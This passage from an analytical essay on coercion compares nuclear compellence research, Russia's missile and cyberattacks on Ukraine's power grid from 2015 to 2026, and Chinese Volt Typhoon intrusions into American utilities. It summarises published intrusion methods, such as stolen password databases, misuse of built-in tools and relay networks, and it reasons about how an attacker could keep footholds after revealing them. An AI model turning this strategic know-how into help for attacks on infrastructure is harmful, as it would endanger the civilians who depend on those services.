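The studies contradict each other less directly than the percentages suggest. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons makes a demand more effective, and most of the targets in their data had none. Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear state. He also counted successful defence as a win, so a state in his data could win by deterring an opponent, without extracting a concession.

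Sechser and Fuhrmann criticised Kroenig for counting each confrontation twice, once from each side. The Cuban crisis, for example, appears as both an American win and a Soviet loss, which makes a small body of evidence look larger. The United States was also the superior side in many of the crises, and it had a strong economy, a large navy and many allies. With so few independent cases, the effect of its nuclear weapons is hard to separate from everything else.

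Kroenig's objection, which Avey quotes, is also fair: even if compellence is harder than deterrence, nuclear weapons may still be relevant to it. A list of explicit threats can also mislead, because a weak state may quietly give way before anyone has to threaten it. The listed demands would then be the ones that targets were most determined to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, but no correction can recover the cases in which a state gave way before it was threatened.

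Other evidence is mixed. Avey reports that Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states tend to prevail quickly in crises with non-nuclear opponents. But he also counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with 19 between non-nuclear states. These totals don't measure how much nuclear weapons deter, because many more pairs of non-nuclear states could have fought, and the nuclear powers tended to be large states with interests far from home. They do show that a state vulnerable to nuclear destruction can still decide to fight a nuclear power.

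The studies give little reason to think that a nuclear arsenal lets a government demand what it likes. There is some evidence that nuclear superiority helps in a serious crisis, but it comes from a few cases that had much else in common.

### Why a deterrent may not extract concessions

Suppose that giving in to a threat would cost a government V, that the threatened harm would cost it H, and that it puts the chance of suffering the harm if it refuses at p. It should give in only if

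pH > V

Nuclear weapons make the threatened harm (H) enormous, but that is not enough to justify a concession if the chance of attack (p) is tiny. If the harm is a thousand times worse than the concession, a government that puts the chance of attack at one in ten thousand should still refuse to concede.

A nuclear threat is usually more believable when it is meant to deter. An invaded country may be fighting for its existence, so its enemy can believe that it would use nuclear weapons despite the consequences. It is much harder to believe that a state would use them because a neighbour refused to hand over a province or change a policy. If the target also has nuclear weapons, it could respond to an attack by destroying the coercer's cities.

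Sechser and Fuhrmann add that threats work better when the coercer could simply take what it is asking for, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they can ruin a province but not govern it, and using them would have severe political consequences for the coercer. This is the distinction between taking and hurting with which Schelling began. When an army is poised to seize something, the owner has a reason to hand it over now, since he is about to lose it anyway.

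Avey argues that states without nuclear weapons understand these limits and exploit them by trying to keep a conflict below the point at which the opponent would gain more than it lost from a nuclear strike. He therefore makes the surprising prediction that weak states are freer than strong ones to fight a nuclear power, because they threaten its survival less. In 1973, for example, Egypt attacked Israeli forces in territory that Israel had occupied six years earlier, but did not try to destroy Israel.

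Kroenig answers that nuclear war can start without anyone deciding to start it. In a crisis, alerts and local fighting create a risk that events will get out of hand, and each side can raise that risk until the other backs down. The side that would suffer less in a war can accept more of this risk. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October fits this account well. But American leaders were frightened too, and Kaysen's figures suggest why. Even if the Soviet Union stood to lose half its people, Kennedy had little reason to see losing only a few million Americans as an advantage worth using.

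### The five conditions

The Soviet Union could reach American cities without defeating a single American division. Its bombers would have had trouble with the air defences, but nothing could stop an intercontinental missile in flight. Defenders also had far fewer opportunities to wear the attack down than in the bombing campaigns of the Second World War.

Kaysen estimated that even a small surviving Soviet force could kill 5 to 13 million Americans. A missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, although one on routine standby might take hours to prepare. That delay might have allowed the United States to destroy the missile before launch, but it would have given people in New York little time to get away.

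Survival was the least certain of the five. An American first strike in 1961 might conceivably have destroyed almost everything that threatened the United States, but American planners could not say how much would survive. By 1963 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee no longer expected a first strike to prevent terrible losses.

Neither government had reliable control of the harm it threatened. Soviet participants said in the 1990s that their commander in Cuba originally had authority to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, though historians disagree about this. Khrushchev reportedly withdrew that authority after Kennedy's speech. American officials did not know that those weapons were on the island, among the 158 nuclear warheads already there. Smith noted that American commanders could not hold back selected parts of the alert force once it had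 been launched. Commanders could recall the bombers until the planes passed a certain line, but after that the plan would have destroyed the Soviet cities that Kaysen wanted to keep as hostages.

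## Ukraine's power grid, 2015-2026: missiles and cyberattacks on the same target

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity supply by hacking and by bombardment. In December 2015 and December 2016, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off power to parts of the country for a few hours. Since October 2022, Russia has fired missiles and drones at power stations, substations and heating plants. By the winter of 2025-26, some Ukrainians had electricity for only a couple of hours a day.

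Missiles and cyberattacks both hit Ukraine's power grid without nuclear weapons and without first defeating Ukraine's army, which stayed in the field throughout. Because both hit the same target, the grid allows an unusually direct comparison between hurting a country with explosives and hurting it through its own control systems.

### Three cyberattacks

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies, according to a joint report by SANS, a training organisation, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) calls it the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack. A second attack hit Kyiv just before midnight on 17 December 2016.

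In April 2022, six weeks into the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency team announced it had stopped a third cyberattack, this one on a regional energy company. A deputy energy minister said the attack could have left two million people without power. According to a government document that reached the press, the attackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but officials called the document preliminary.

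| | December 2015 | December 2016 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers cut off | about 225,000 | part of northern Kyiv | none confirmed |
| Time without power | up to six hours | just over an hour | none confirmed |
| Preparation | about six months | at least several months | more than a month |
| How service continued | staff switched the power back on by hand | staff switched the power back on by hand | defenders stopped the attack in time |

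Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* gives the preparation time for 2015, and CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives the six hours. All the preparation times are probably too short, because investigators can only date the earliest activity they find.

The attackers got less for their effort the second time. They had spent months inside the network of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, but caused an outage that most of Kyiv slept through. Ukrainian engineers' experience of running their equipment by hand helped them recover quickly. A more automated utility might take longer.

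### The missile campaign

Russia began its mass strikes on Ukraine's grid on 10 October 2022, two days after an explosion damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea. The International Energy Agency estimates that in the first year of the war Ukraine lost 19 gigawatts (GW) of the roughly 38 GW of generating capacity it could turn on when needed. That loss includes Europe's largest nuclear power station, which Russian troops captured in March 2022. After more strikes in the spring of 2024, Ukraine had 12 GW left. It restored 3 GW before the next winter and kept adding capacity in 2025.

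Russia then undid much of the repair. It had attacked the energy system 5,796 times by February 2026, according to a report by the research group Green Deal Ukraina, summarised in Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ станом на лютий 2026р здійснила майже 5,8 тис. атак на енергосистему*. At the worst point of that winter, Ukraine's conventional plants could produce 10.5 to 12 GW, while peak demand was about 18 GW.

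That left a gap of 6 to 7.5 GW. Ukraine can import electricity from the European Union, but RBC-Ukraine's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне* gives the limit as 2.45 GW, which Ukraine shares with Moldova. Even with all of those imports, Ukraine would have been 3.5 to 5 GW short at the peak, so the authorities rationed power.

In August 2026 the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 per cent of Ukraine's generating capacity, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. The IEA's figures imply a smaller loss of about two thirds by 2024. Shmyhal started from a larger pre-war total of 54 GW, and "damaged" can include plants that engineers have since repaired.

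### What the strikes did to civilians

The UN human rights office said in early 2026 that rolling outages had routinely lasted up to 18 hours a day in the preceding months, according to UN Ukraine. Russia also struck the central plants that heat most city homes. Hundreds of thousands of people lost heating, many of them for weeks, as temperatures fell below −20°C in Ukraine's coldest winter since 2010. Tall buildings had no running water, schools closed and some people left home. The office's later update, *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation*, covers December 2025 to May 2026.

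Weapons also killed and injured more people. ODIHR (2026), the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found 45 per cent more verified civilian casualties in government-held areas in those six months than a year earlier. But much of this harm came from attacks other than those on the grid. UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that fighting killed at least 161 civilians and injured 757 in January 2026. Long-range missiles and drones caused 54 of the deaths and 305 of the injuries, and not all of those weapons were aimed at the grid. However, a count of people hit by weapons leaves out anyone who died because a flat was freezing or a medical device had no power.

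Russia resumed mass strikes on the grid in late summer 2026. On 3 November it hit energy facilities in ten regions and stopped three thermal power plants. *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (Kyiv Independent) describes this as the largest such attack of the year. Many people had begun to leave Kyiv. Strikes on 13 November killed four civilians and injured more than 40 (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*).

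DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, reconnected nearly eight million households in November, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*. That figure must count many homes more than once, but it still suggests how much larger this campaign is than the cyberattacks. If all 225,000 customers affected in December 2015 had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. The outages DTEK repaired in November would exceed that even if each had lasted only 15 minutes.

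The winter could still get much worse. The think tank DiXi Group forecasts that Ukraine will be short of power in 8 per cent of hours between November and March, by up to 2.57 GW, if the attacks don't intensify and the weather is moderate. If Russia steps up its attacks, it forecasts shortages in 68 per cent of hours, by up to 5.67 GW, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. The milder forecast doesn't count local blackouts in cities whose substations are damaged. The IEA also considers a shortage likely.

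### Shooting down 94 per cent

On the night of 20 November 2026, Russia attacked one of the most important substations in western Ukraine and other targets. *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine*, in the Kyiv Independent, gives the Ukrainian air force's figures.

| | Launched | Shot down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles | 84 | 79 | 94% |
| Attack drones | 404 | 380 | 94% |
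| Ballistic missiles | not stated | 3 | not known |

Five cruise missiles and 24 drones got past the defences, along with an unknown number of ballistic missiles. The air force recorded hits at 23 places, and in the morning ten regions and parts of Kyiv had no electricity. Outsiders can't check the interception figures, and the air force has a reason to overstate them. If it did, the defence was worse than it claimed, and because the damage is known, that would strengthen the point about the defence.

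Losses of 5 per cent per raid could wear out a bomber force in the Second World War. Russia can lose 94 per cent of the cruise missiles and drones it launches in a night and attack again the next week, because each is built to be used only once. Its attacks are limited by how many it can build or buy.

Most of the missiles and drones that Russia uses carry less explosive than Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944, which carried about a ton. But the V-2 could hardly be aimed at anything smaller than a city, whereas a modern missile can hit a particular transformer on which hundreds of thousands of people depend. Schelling's judgement that such a payload was too small to matter is therefore weaker when the missiles are accurate and the target country runs on electricity.

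### Punishment or denial?

Russia's government has said that it strikes energy facilities because they support Ukraine's armed forces and arms industry, which would make the strikes a form of denial. Ukraine's railways, which carry troops and weapons, run largely on electricity. ODIHR found that attacks on railways and ports also increased in 2026, which fits an effort to stop supplies. The strikes also force Ukraine to use scarce interceptors around cities, where they can't protect the army.

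Statements by Russian officials are part of the evidence that the strikes are meant as punishment. In November 2022 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Ukraine's leaders could end the suffering of civilians by meeting Russia's demands, which is the kind of coercive offer that Schelling described. The choice of targets and the timing of the strikes also suggest punishment. Russia has attacked plants that heat blocks of flats, which does little to weaken an army, though some of these plants also generate electricity. The heaviest strikes come as the weather turns cold.

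The choice of targets doesn't show whether Russia meant to hurt industry or civilians. Russia has also attacked gas production, and strikes in October 2025 reportedly affected 60 per cent of Ukraine's capacity, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine*. Losing gas hurts both factories and households. The UN human rights office thinks the scale of the attacks suggests that Russia meant to disable the whole network, according to Gwara Media's *UN reports 40% increase in civilian death in Ukraine*. Russia may well have wanted both effects, as supporters of the blockade of Germany did, without having to decide which would work.

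By late 2026 neither the missiles nor the cyberattacks had worked well enough to end the war. Ukraine's output of military drones rose to millions a year while the strikes continued, much as German arms production had risen under Allied bombing. Russian troops were still fighting their way forward.

### Did Ukrainians become more willing to give in?

At first the strikes had no visible effect on public opinion. On 21-23 October 2022, less than two weeks after they began, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked people to choose between two statements. 86 per cent agreed that Ukraine had to continue armed resistance even if the shelling of its cities went on, while 10 per cent said it should negotiate to stop the shelling as soon as possible, even if that meant concessions to Russia.

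Public opinion later shifted towards negotiation. The polling company Gallup has asked Ukrainians whether their country should "continue fighting until it wins the war" or seek to negotiate an end to it as soon as possible. The share who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 per cent in September 2022 to 63 per cent in 2023, 38 per cent in 2024 and 24 per cent in July 2025, when 69 per cent preferred negotiations.

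The blackouts probably contributed to the fall in support for fighting on, but the timing suggests they weren't the main cause. Support fell by only 10 points across the first winter of strikes, then by 25 points in the following year, after Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive had failed and while American aid was in doubt. Families had also lost more men by then.

Ukrainians who wanted negotiations also did not necessarily accept Russia's terms. In a December 2024 poll by the Kyiv institute, 51 per cent said Ukraine should give up no territory under any circumstances, even if the war lasted longer and put its independence at risk. Another 38 per cent would have given up some territory for a quick peace that kept Ukraine independent. All of these polls came before the winter of 2025-26, when the outages were worst, so they can't rule out a larger effect since.

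The government's decisions followed a similar course. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson a month after the strikes began, and President Zelensky kept demanding a complete Russian withdrawal. In March 2025 Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire that left Russian troops where they were. The United States had suspended military aid and intelligence sharing a week earlier, which explains that concession better than the blackouts do.

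Ukrainians also have reason to doubt that surrender would end their suffering. The UN human rights office reports that Russian forces executed at least 16 captured soldiers between mid-November and January, and that the authorities in occupied areas conscript people by force. People who expect occupation to be worse than the cold have little reason to surrender, so punishment may be less likely to work in Ukraine than in a dispute over something smaller. The campaign is still consistent with Pape's doubts about punishment.

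### Speed, intensity and control

After the first two cyberattacks, many people expected more serious ones in a full-scale war. *The Subversive Trilemma*, by the ETH Zürich researcher Lennart Maschmeyer, explains why that might not happen. Maschmeyer compares the hopes for cyberwar to the early belief that aircraft would make ordinary warfare obsolete. He argues that cyber operations are a form of subversion because, like older forms such as planting spies, they secretly turn part of an opponent's own system against it.

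Secrecy limits cyberattacks in three ways. They are slow, because an attacker needs time to learn an unfamiliar system and find its weaknesses. Most computers were not built to cause physical damage, which limits how much harm the attacker can do. The attacker also has only partial control of someone else's system, which may behave unexpectedly, and the victim may find the intruder and lock them out.

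Improving a cyberattack's speed, power or reliability usually makes one of the others worse. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the system, and so is more likely to fail or be noticed. A bigger effect requires getting into more of the system, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to find the intruder. Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma, and concludes that most such operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to have much strategic value. He drew on Russia's five major disruptive operations against Ukraine, according to Modern War Institute's *The myth of cyberwar and the realities of subversion*.

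The attacks on the grid fit the argument fairly well. The 2015 attack took at least six months to prepare and cut power for at most six hours. Another Russian operation, the NotPetya malware of June 2017, did far more damage, but the attackers lost control of it, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

Maschmeyer says in Lawfare that evidence from the war since 2022 largely confirms his expectations, though he treats the sabotage of the grid in 2022 as an exception. The security company Mandiant found that hackers had caused an outage on 10 October 2022, the day the mass missile strikes began. The damage from the missiles made the outage hard to notice, and no outsider has been able to say how many customers it affected.

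Russia has carried out few successful cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid since 2022, but this is weaker evidence about what such attacks can do than it appears, because Russia also had missiles. A state that can blow up a substation has less reason to spend months breaking into its computers. The small number of successful attacks may partly reflect Russia's use of missiles instead, as well as the work of Ukrainian defenders who had been practising since 2015.

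### Were the attackers short of people?

Healey (2022), a cyber policy scholar, replied that the trilemma leaves out several key factors. One possible omission is the supply of skilled labour. Few people understand both how to break into a network unnoticed and how a power system behaves. If a small team has to do all the work, an operation will be slow and can cover only a few targets, even if secrecy itself doesn't impose those limits.

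The December 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 75,000 customers at each of three electricity companies. To cut off ten times as many people, attackers would need to have 30 companies ready to attack at once. Suppose that one team can prepare three companies every six months and keeps its access to each for a year afterwards. The team would then have six ready at any time, and five teams would have 30. On these assumptions, the size of an attack is limited mostly by staffing, so it matters whether AI systems could do the work.

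But the result depends just as much on how quickly the defenders find the intruders. If they usually find them within three months, a preparation that takes six months will rarely be finished, however many teams are at work. Maschmeyer points out in a Lawfare article that a victim who discovers an operation can end it with fairly simple steps, such as revoking passwords and removing the malware. More intruders also make it more likely that one of them will make a mistake and put every utility on alert.

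Labour also doesn't explain why power returned so soon. In 2015 and 2016 the attackers cut the supply, but engineers restored it within hours because the equipment that carried the power was mostly intact. Extra staff could help attackers reach more utilities at once, and perhaps find ways to do lasting damage. The objection is therefore stronger on speed and the number of targets than on how long the harm lasts.

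### The five conditions

Russia could hit Ukraine's power grid with missiles and cyberattacks without first defeating Ukraine's army. The missiles flew over that army and through some of the densest air defences in the world, and the hackers never had to cross the front. The hackers' access was less dependable, though, as their failed attack in April 2022 shows.

The cyberattacks caused an inconvenience. The missile campaign was large enough to make life miserable for millions of people, but not to stop the state from working. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) concludes that Ukraine avoided a system collapse despite heavy damage.

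A missile arrives within hours of the order to fire it, but the campaign has been slow, with more than four years between the first mass strike and those of November 2026. Engineers repaired equipment between attacks, and Ukraine could import electricity because it had connected its grid to Europe's in March 2022, before the campaign began. A cyberattack takes months to prepare, but its effect can appear within minutes and disappear the same day.

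Ukraine's attacks have not eliminated Russia's ability to strike. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones smuggled into Russia damaged or destroyed bombers at their bases, but the Russian strikes continued. A hacker's access to a network, by contrast, lasts only until somebody finds it. Ukraine has also attacked oil refineries and the power supply of Russia's Belgorod region, so each side can now hurt the other without stopping the harm to itself.

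Russia can stop launching missiles whenever it wants. In March 2025 both governments agreed to halt attacks on energy facilities for 30 days, though each accused the other of breaking the agreement. But Russia can't quickly undo the damage. Large transformers take a long time to build, so Ukrainians would still be cold for months after a concession. An outage caused by hackers is much easier to reverse, but it is hard to threaten in advance, because an attacker that proves it has access also shows the victim where to look.

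## Volt Typhoon: access to American utilities held in reserve

In May 2023 the United States and its allies exposed a group of Chinese government hackers that Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into the networks of American organisations that provide essential services but did very little once inside, and nobody has publicly linked it to a blackout. American agencies later concluded that it was preparing to disrupt power, water, transport and communications in a crisis or war, most likely over Taiwan.

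Russia's hackers used their access to Ukraine's grid and lost most of it. Volt Typhoon raises the question of whether hidden, unused access gives a state any power to hurt, as a nuclear missile does while it stays in its submarine.

### What the agencies found

The fullest public evidence is a joint advisory of February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI after they had investigated several break-ins. The agencies confirmed that Volt Typhoon had entered the office networks of multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the American mainland and in US territories, including Guam. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

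Volt Typhoon's hackers usually got in through a router, firewall or remote-access device that faced the internet. Then they stole an administrator's password and copied the database that stores everyone's passwords in scrambled form. After unscrambling the passwords, they could log in as ordinary employees and use the tools already on the computers, so security software had little to detect. At some victims they may have avoided logging in outside working hours. They also came back to keep their stolen passwords current, and probably copied one victim's password databases from three servers over four years.

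To turn off the power, hackers need access to the control systems that open circuit breakers and run pumps, not just to an office network. The agencies had much less evidence that the group had reached these systems. In one confirmed case it had moved into a control system and could have moved on to a second. At a water utility, it spent nine months working its way to a server next to the control equipment. It could have used connection settings saved on that server to reach treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

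The agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing for disruption, because its choice of targets and how little it did after stealing passwords did not look like ordinary spying. The inference seems sound, since a small water utility has few secrets worth five years of work. But this evidence shows less about how much damage the hackers could have done than about what they wanted to do.

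### Removed, and back again

In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV-botnet, a network of hacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide where its traffic came from. The American telecoms company Lumen publicly exposed the botnet the same month. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that the part of the botnet that scanned for new targets went quiet for about fifteen days after the exposure. According to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), the group quickly set up new servers, and researchers saw traffic moving through them again in September 2024.

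American officials nevertheless thought they had won. In July 2025 Kristina Walter of the NSA said that the hackers had "really failed" to stay hidden, and that the government had taught companies how to find them. TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure* reports her remarks and describes a break-in at the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the group had access to the utility's control network for ten months in 2023.

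Later evidence makes Walter's claim look too optimistic. In a February 2026 press report reposted by SoylentNews, Robert Lee, head of the security company Dragos, said the hackers kept breaking into American electric, oil and gas companies in 2025. He said they had got "inside the control loop" that runs industrial equipment. Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks, did not name the victims, so outsiders can't check how serious the break-ins were.

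In October 2026 Lumen's researchers revealed that the group had been using a second hidden network, which Lumen called Silent Train, for about three years. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) explains that for each session the hackers built a chain of up to six hacked devices, ending with one inside the United States so that the traffic looked local. They used the early chains once and then restored the devices to their original state. Lumen's monitoring has led to warnings to hundreds of victims.

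Most of those victims were probably not utilities. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) cites a report that most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties. It also repeats a claim by two unnamed people that several utilities had dealt with problems related to the group over the past year. Lumen's lead researcher warned against treating Lumen's observations as a complete count.

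The public evidence becomes thinner at each step from access to damage.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The group entered office networks | American agencies confirmed this at multiple organisations |
| It reached control systems | The agencies confirmed one case, and press reports describe others |
| It could have interrupted a service | Likely at a few sites, judging by its access |
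| It could interrupt many services at once | Inferred, with no public estimate of how many |
| It has interrupted one | No publicly known case |

The last row is little evidence for or against the two above it, because a group saving its access for a war would not have used it yet. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, an American energy official, who thought hackers were probably already inside infrastructure networks and waiting. He may be right, but his claim would be hard to disprove.

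### To delay an army or to frighten a country

If China attacked Taiwan, it would want American forces to arrive late. Bases depend on civilian electricity, water, ports and telephone lines. Cutting these off would be denial, because it could slow the forces down whatever the American government decided. The Record describes the break-ins in Guam and near other bases as having this aim. Silent Train's most frequent targets were in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have large military sites and support operations in the Pacific. Fitzsimmons was especially worried about bases that get their power from small-town utilities with one person working on IT.

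China might instead want to use punishment to keep the US government out of the war, by making Americans suffer or by threatening beforehand to do so. Federal officials told Congress in January 2024 that the campaign showed a new willingness to cause "societal panic", Axios reported. Littleton fits this reading better, since a small utility in Massachusetts matters little to a war in the Pacific. But the hackers may have chosen it because it was easy to enter, or for practice.

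The same blackout could delay an army or serve as punishment, and *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) gives both as possible purposes. The choice still matters before a war, because an attack meant to delay an army works best as a surprise, while a threat of punishment can't work unless the other side knows about it.

China has mostly behaved as if it wanted to preserve surprise. Its hackers erased their tracks, and its government has publicly denied the accusations. In 2024 a Chinese state computer-virus centre accused American agencies of inventing the Volt Typhoon story to get bigger budgets. In August 2026, after the United States acted against a different Chinese hacking operation, China's embassy said that Beijing opposed all cyberattacks and that Washington used the issue to smear China, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese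 hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*.

China may have been less guarded in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that a Chinese official had made indirect remarks about the break-ins at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. Most of the Americans there took the remarks as an admission and as a warning about supporting Taiwan. If they understood the remarks correctly, China was trying to use the access as a threat after the United States had exposed it. The main purpose of the access still seems to be delaying American forces, with intimidation as a secondary benefit.

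### Gartzke's objection

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that people who worry about cyberattacks focus too much on what hackers could do and too little on what they would gain. In his view, most damage done through networks is temporary. It may be very costly, but engineers will soon repair it, and the victim can't recover its losses by giving in. So an attack matters later only if it changes the balance of power or shows what the attacker could do again.

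Gartzke illustrates this with Pearl Harbor. If Japan's bombs in 1941 could have disabled American ships only for hours, days or perhaps weeks, Japan would have started a war with an angry enemy whose fleet would soon be working again. The attack would have made sense only if Japan had used the time to do something lasting, and Gartzke thinks the same is true of cyberattacks. He concludes that they mostly help states that already have strong armed forces. Since no foreign military could conquer the United States, he thinks cyberattacks on it are at most a nuisance.

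This last step doesn't follow in a war over Taiwan. China would only need to establish itself on the island before American forces arrived, not conquer the United States. A week of confusion at ports and bases could help it do that, even if everything worked again afterwards. Gartzke's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that blackouts alone would make Washington give in, but it makes the denial reading more plausible, because China would have an army ready to exploit the delay.

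*A cyber disagreement* contrasts Gartzke's view with that of Lucas Kello, who thinks it is a mistake to judge cyberattacks by whether they amount to war. They can affect a country's security by doing harm that falls between war and peace. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such attacks are unimportant, but a country can suffer serious harm without making a concession.

A stronger objection is that the damage may last. In 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. If hackers could do this to many generators or transformers, repairs could take months. There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon can do this, though it stole documents about relays and switchgear from one victim.

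### What a threat would have to do

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) ask what a state would need in order to coerce another through its networks. They start with four requirements from the general theory of coercion. The coercer must communicate its threat clearly, and the target must find the threat credible, expect to lose more by resisting than by giving in, and have some assurance that it will escape the harm if it complies.

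China could easily tell the United States to stay out of a war over Taiwan or lose electricity at home, but the reported hint in Geneva was far less explicit. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* specifies that the target must know what to change, by when, and what it will lose by complying or resisting. The Americans in Geneva apparently had to infer whether they had heard a threat at all.

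Cutting off power probably wouldn't do enough harm to make the United States abandon Taiwan. Hackers have so far cut off power in Ukraine for hours at a time, while abandoning Taiwan would damage American interests for decades. The attack might also make Americans more determined to fight, as Pearl Harbor did. Longer outages would put more pressure on the United States to give in, especially in winter or if they spread to water systems and hospitals.

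Beijing would also find it hard to assure Washington that giving in would end the threat. Washington could not check that the hackers had left, so it would have to expect the same threat the next time the two governments disagreed. Neither government could check whether the other was keeping a mutual promise to leave utilities alone.

### Showing the weapon without losing it

Credibility is the hardest requirement for hidden access to meet. A navy can show what its missile submarines can do by firing a test missile in front of the press and publishing the range, and an enemy will still not know where the other submarines are. Gartzke makes the same point about stealth aircraft, which the United States revealed years before other countries could do much with the knowledge.

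A hacker's ability to do harm depends mostly on having access to the target's systems. Gartzke imagines a foreign power that can switch off another country's mobile phones and threatens to do so. The target has good reason to suspect a bluff. If the foreign power demonstrates its access to prove the threat is real, engineers can find the weakness and fix it. He calls such capabilities "use and lose", because using them or proving they exist helps the defender. War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* lists this among the reasons cyber operations coerce poorly, along with their low impact and the ease of reversing most of them.

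Hidden access resembles a nuclear force in that both can sit unused for years and rely on concealment. But a defender can remove hackers from its own computers without attacking anyone, whereas sinking a nuclear-armed submarine would be an act of war. Access can also disappear by accident, when a utility replaces an old router or an administrator changes a password. The attacker may not know how much of its access still works, and checking risks discovery. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) noted that a government may find it has no cyber operation ready when it wants one.

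As with vulnerable missiles, a government that expects to soon lose its access has a reason to use it early in a crisis, before it has finished bargaining.

### Can the attacker get around this?

One reply is that a state with many footholds can afford to reveal one. It could black out a single town and claim that it can do the same to fifty others. Suppose that it has 50 footholds and that each has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the search that follows. On average five will survive. If the chances are independent, the probability of losing all of them is

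0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. But if all 50 depend on the same trick, and the defenders have a 90 per cent chance of discovering it, the probability of losing everything is 90 per cent. The average number of survivors is five in both cases.

Volt Typhoon's footholds were probably somewhere in between. The group used several software flaws and many kinds of device. *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director spoke in April 2026 of "numerous, evolving covert networks", though these are routes to victims, not footholds inside them. But the group's methods had enough in common for defenders to exploit. The NSA taught companies to look for the way it used stolen passwords. Although Silent Train never used the same path twice, Lumen's researchers still found a pattern they could search for, their lead researcher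 told McLaughlin.

China could reveal its access to American utilities and might still keep it for a while, because repairs are slow. To remove Volt Typhoon, CISA advises victims to disconnect their networks from the internet, reset every password and check the settings of all their network equipment. A utility with one IT employee might need weeks, and some control equipment can't be updated without a shutdown. If China gave Washington three days to answer, most utilities could not finish in time. They could still disconnect their control systems and run their equipment by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did, though American utilities may have less practice at it.

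The attacker might also rely on its victim to show that the threat is real. American officials have told the public for three years that Chinese hackers are inside the country's infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that Chris Butera, a CISA official, said in October 2026 that this included control systems. China can therefore hint at a threat that many Americans already believe, without revealing any computer it has compromised.

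This is probably the best of the three replies. It resembles the Soviet position in 1961, when American planners could not be sure of destroying every missile before it was fired. The United States can't be sure it has found every hacker. But one missed missile could have killed a million people, while one missed foothold might leave a town without power for a day. Doubt therefore gives much less protection to access that does modest damage at each site than it gives to a nuclear force.

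### The five conditions

Volt Typhoon broke into the networks of American utilities, including some in Hawaii and Guam, without having to fight the Pacific fleet that protects those islands or anyone else. Its access to office networks is well documented. The evidence that it also reached the control systems is good for a few places and unclear for the rest.

Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much harm China could do with this access, and the government itself may not know. If it could cut off five companies the size of those that hackers blacked out in Ukraine in 2015, about 375,000 customers would lose power. Cutting off the same number of customers around ports and military bases at the start of a war could matter far more.

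The preparation took years, but China could do it in peacetime. If the access still worked when China chose to use it, outages could begin within minutes, before ships could leave harbour.

Any single foothold is easy to destroy once someone finds it, but the campaign has been much more durable because the hackers work from China and can break in again. Lee said one associated group was attacking flaws within 48 hours of their announcement. But a group that has just lost its access may need months to rebuild it, which is too long if its government needs that access within days.

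China can hold back an attack for as long as its hackers stay hidden. Once it attacked, its control would depend on the behavior of American equipment it doesn't know well, and an outage could spread further than it intended or do almost nothing. If Washington complied, China could stop sending commands, but American engineers would have to restore power.

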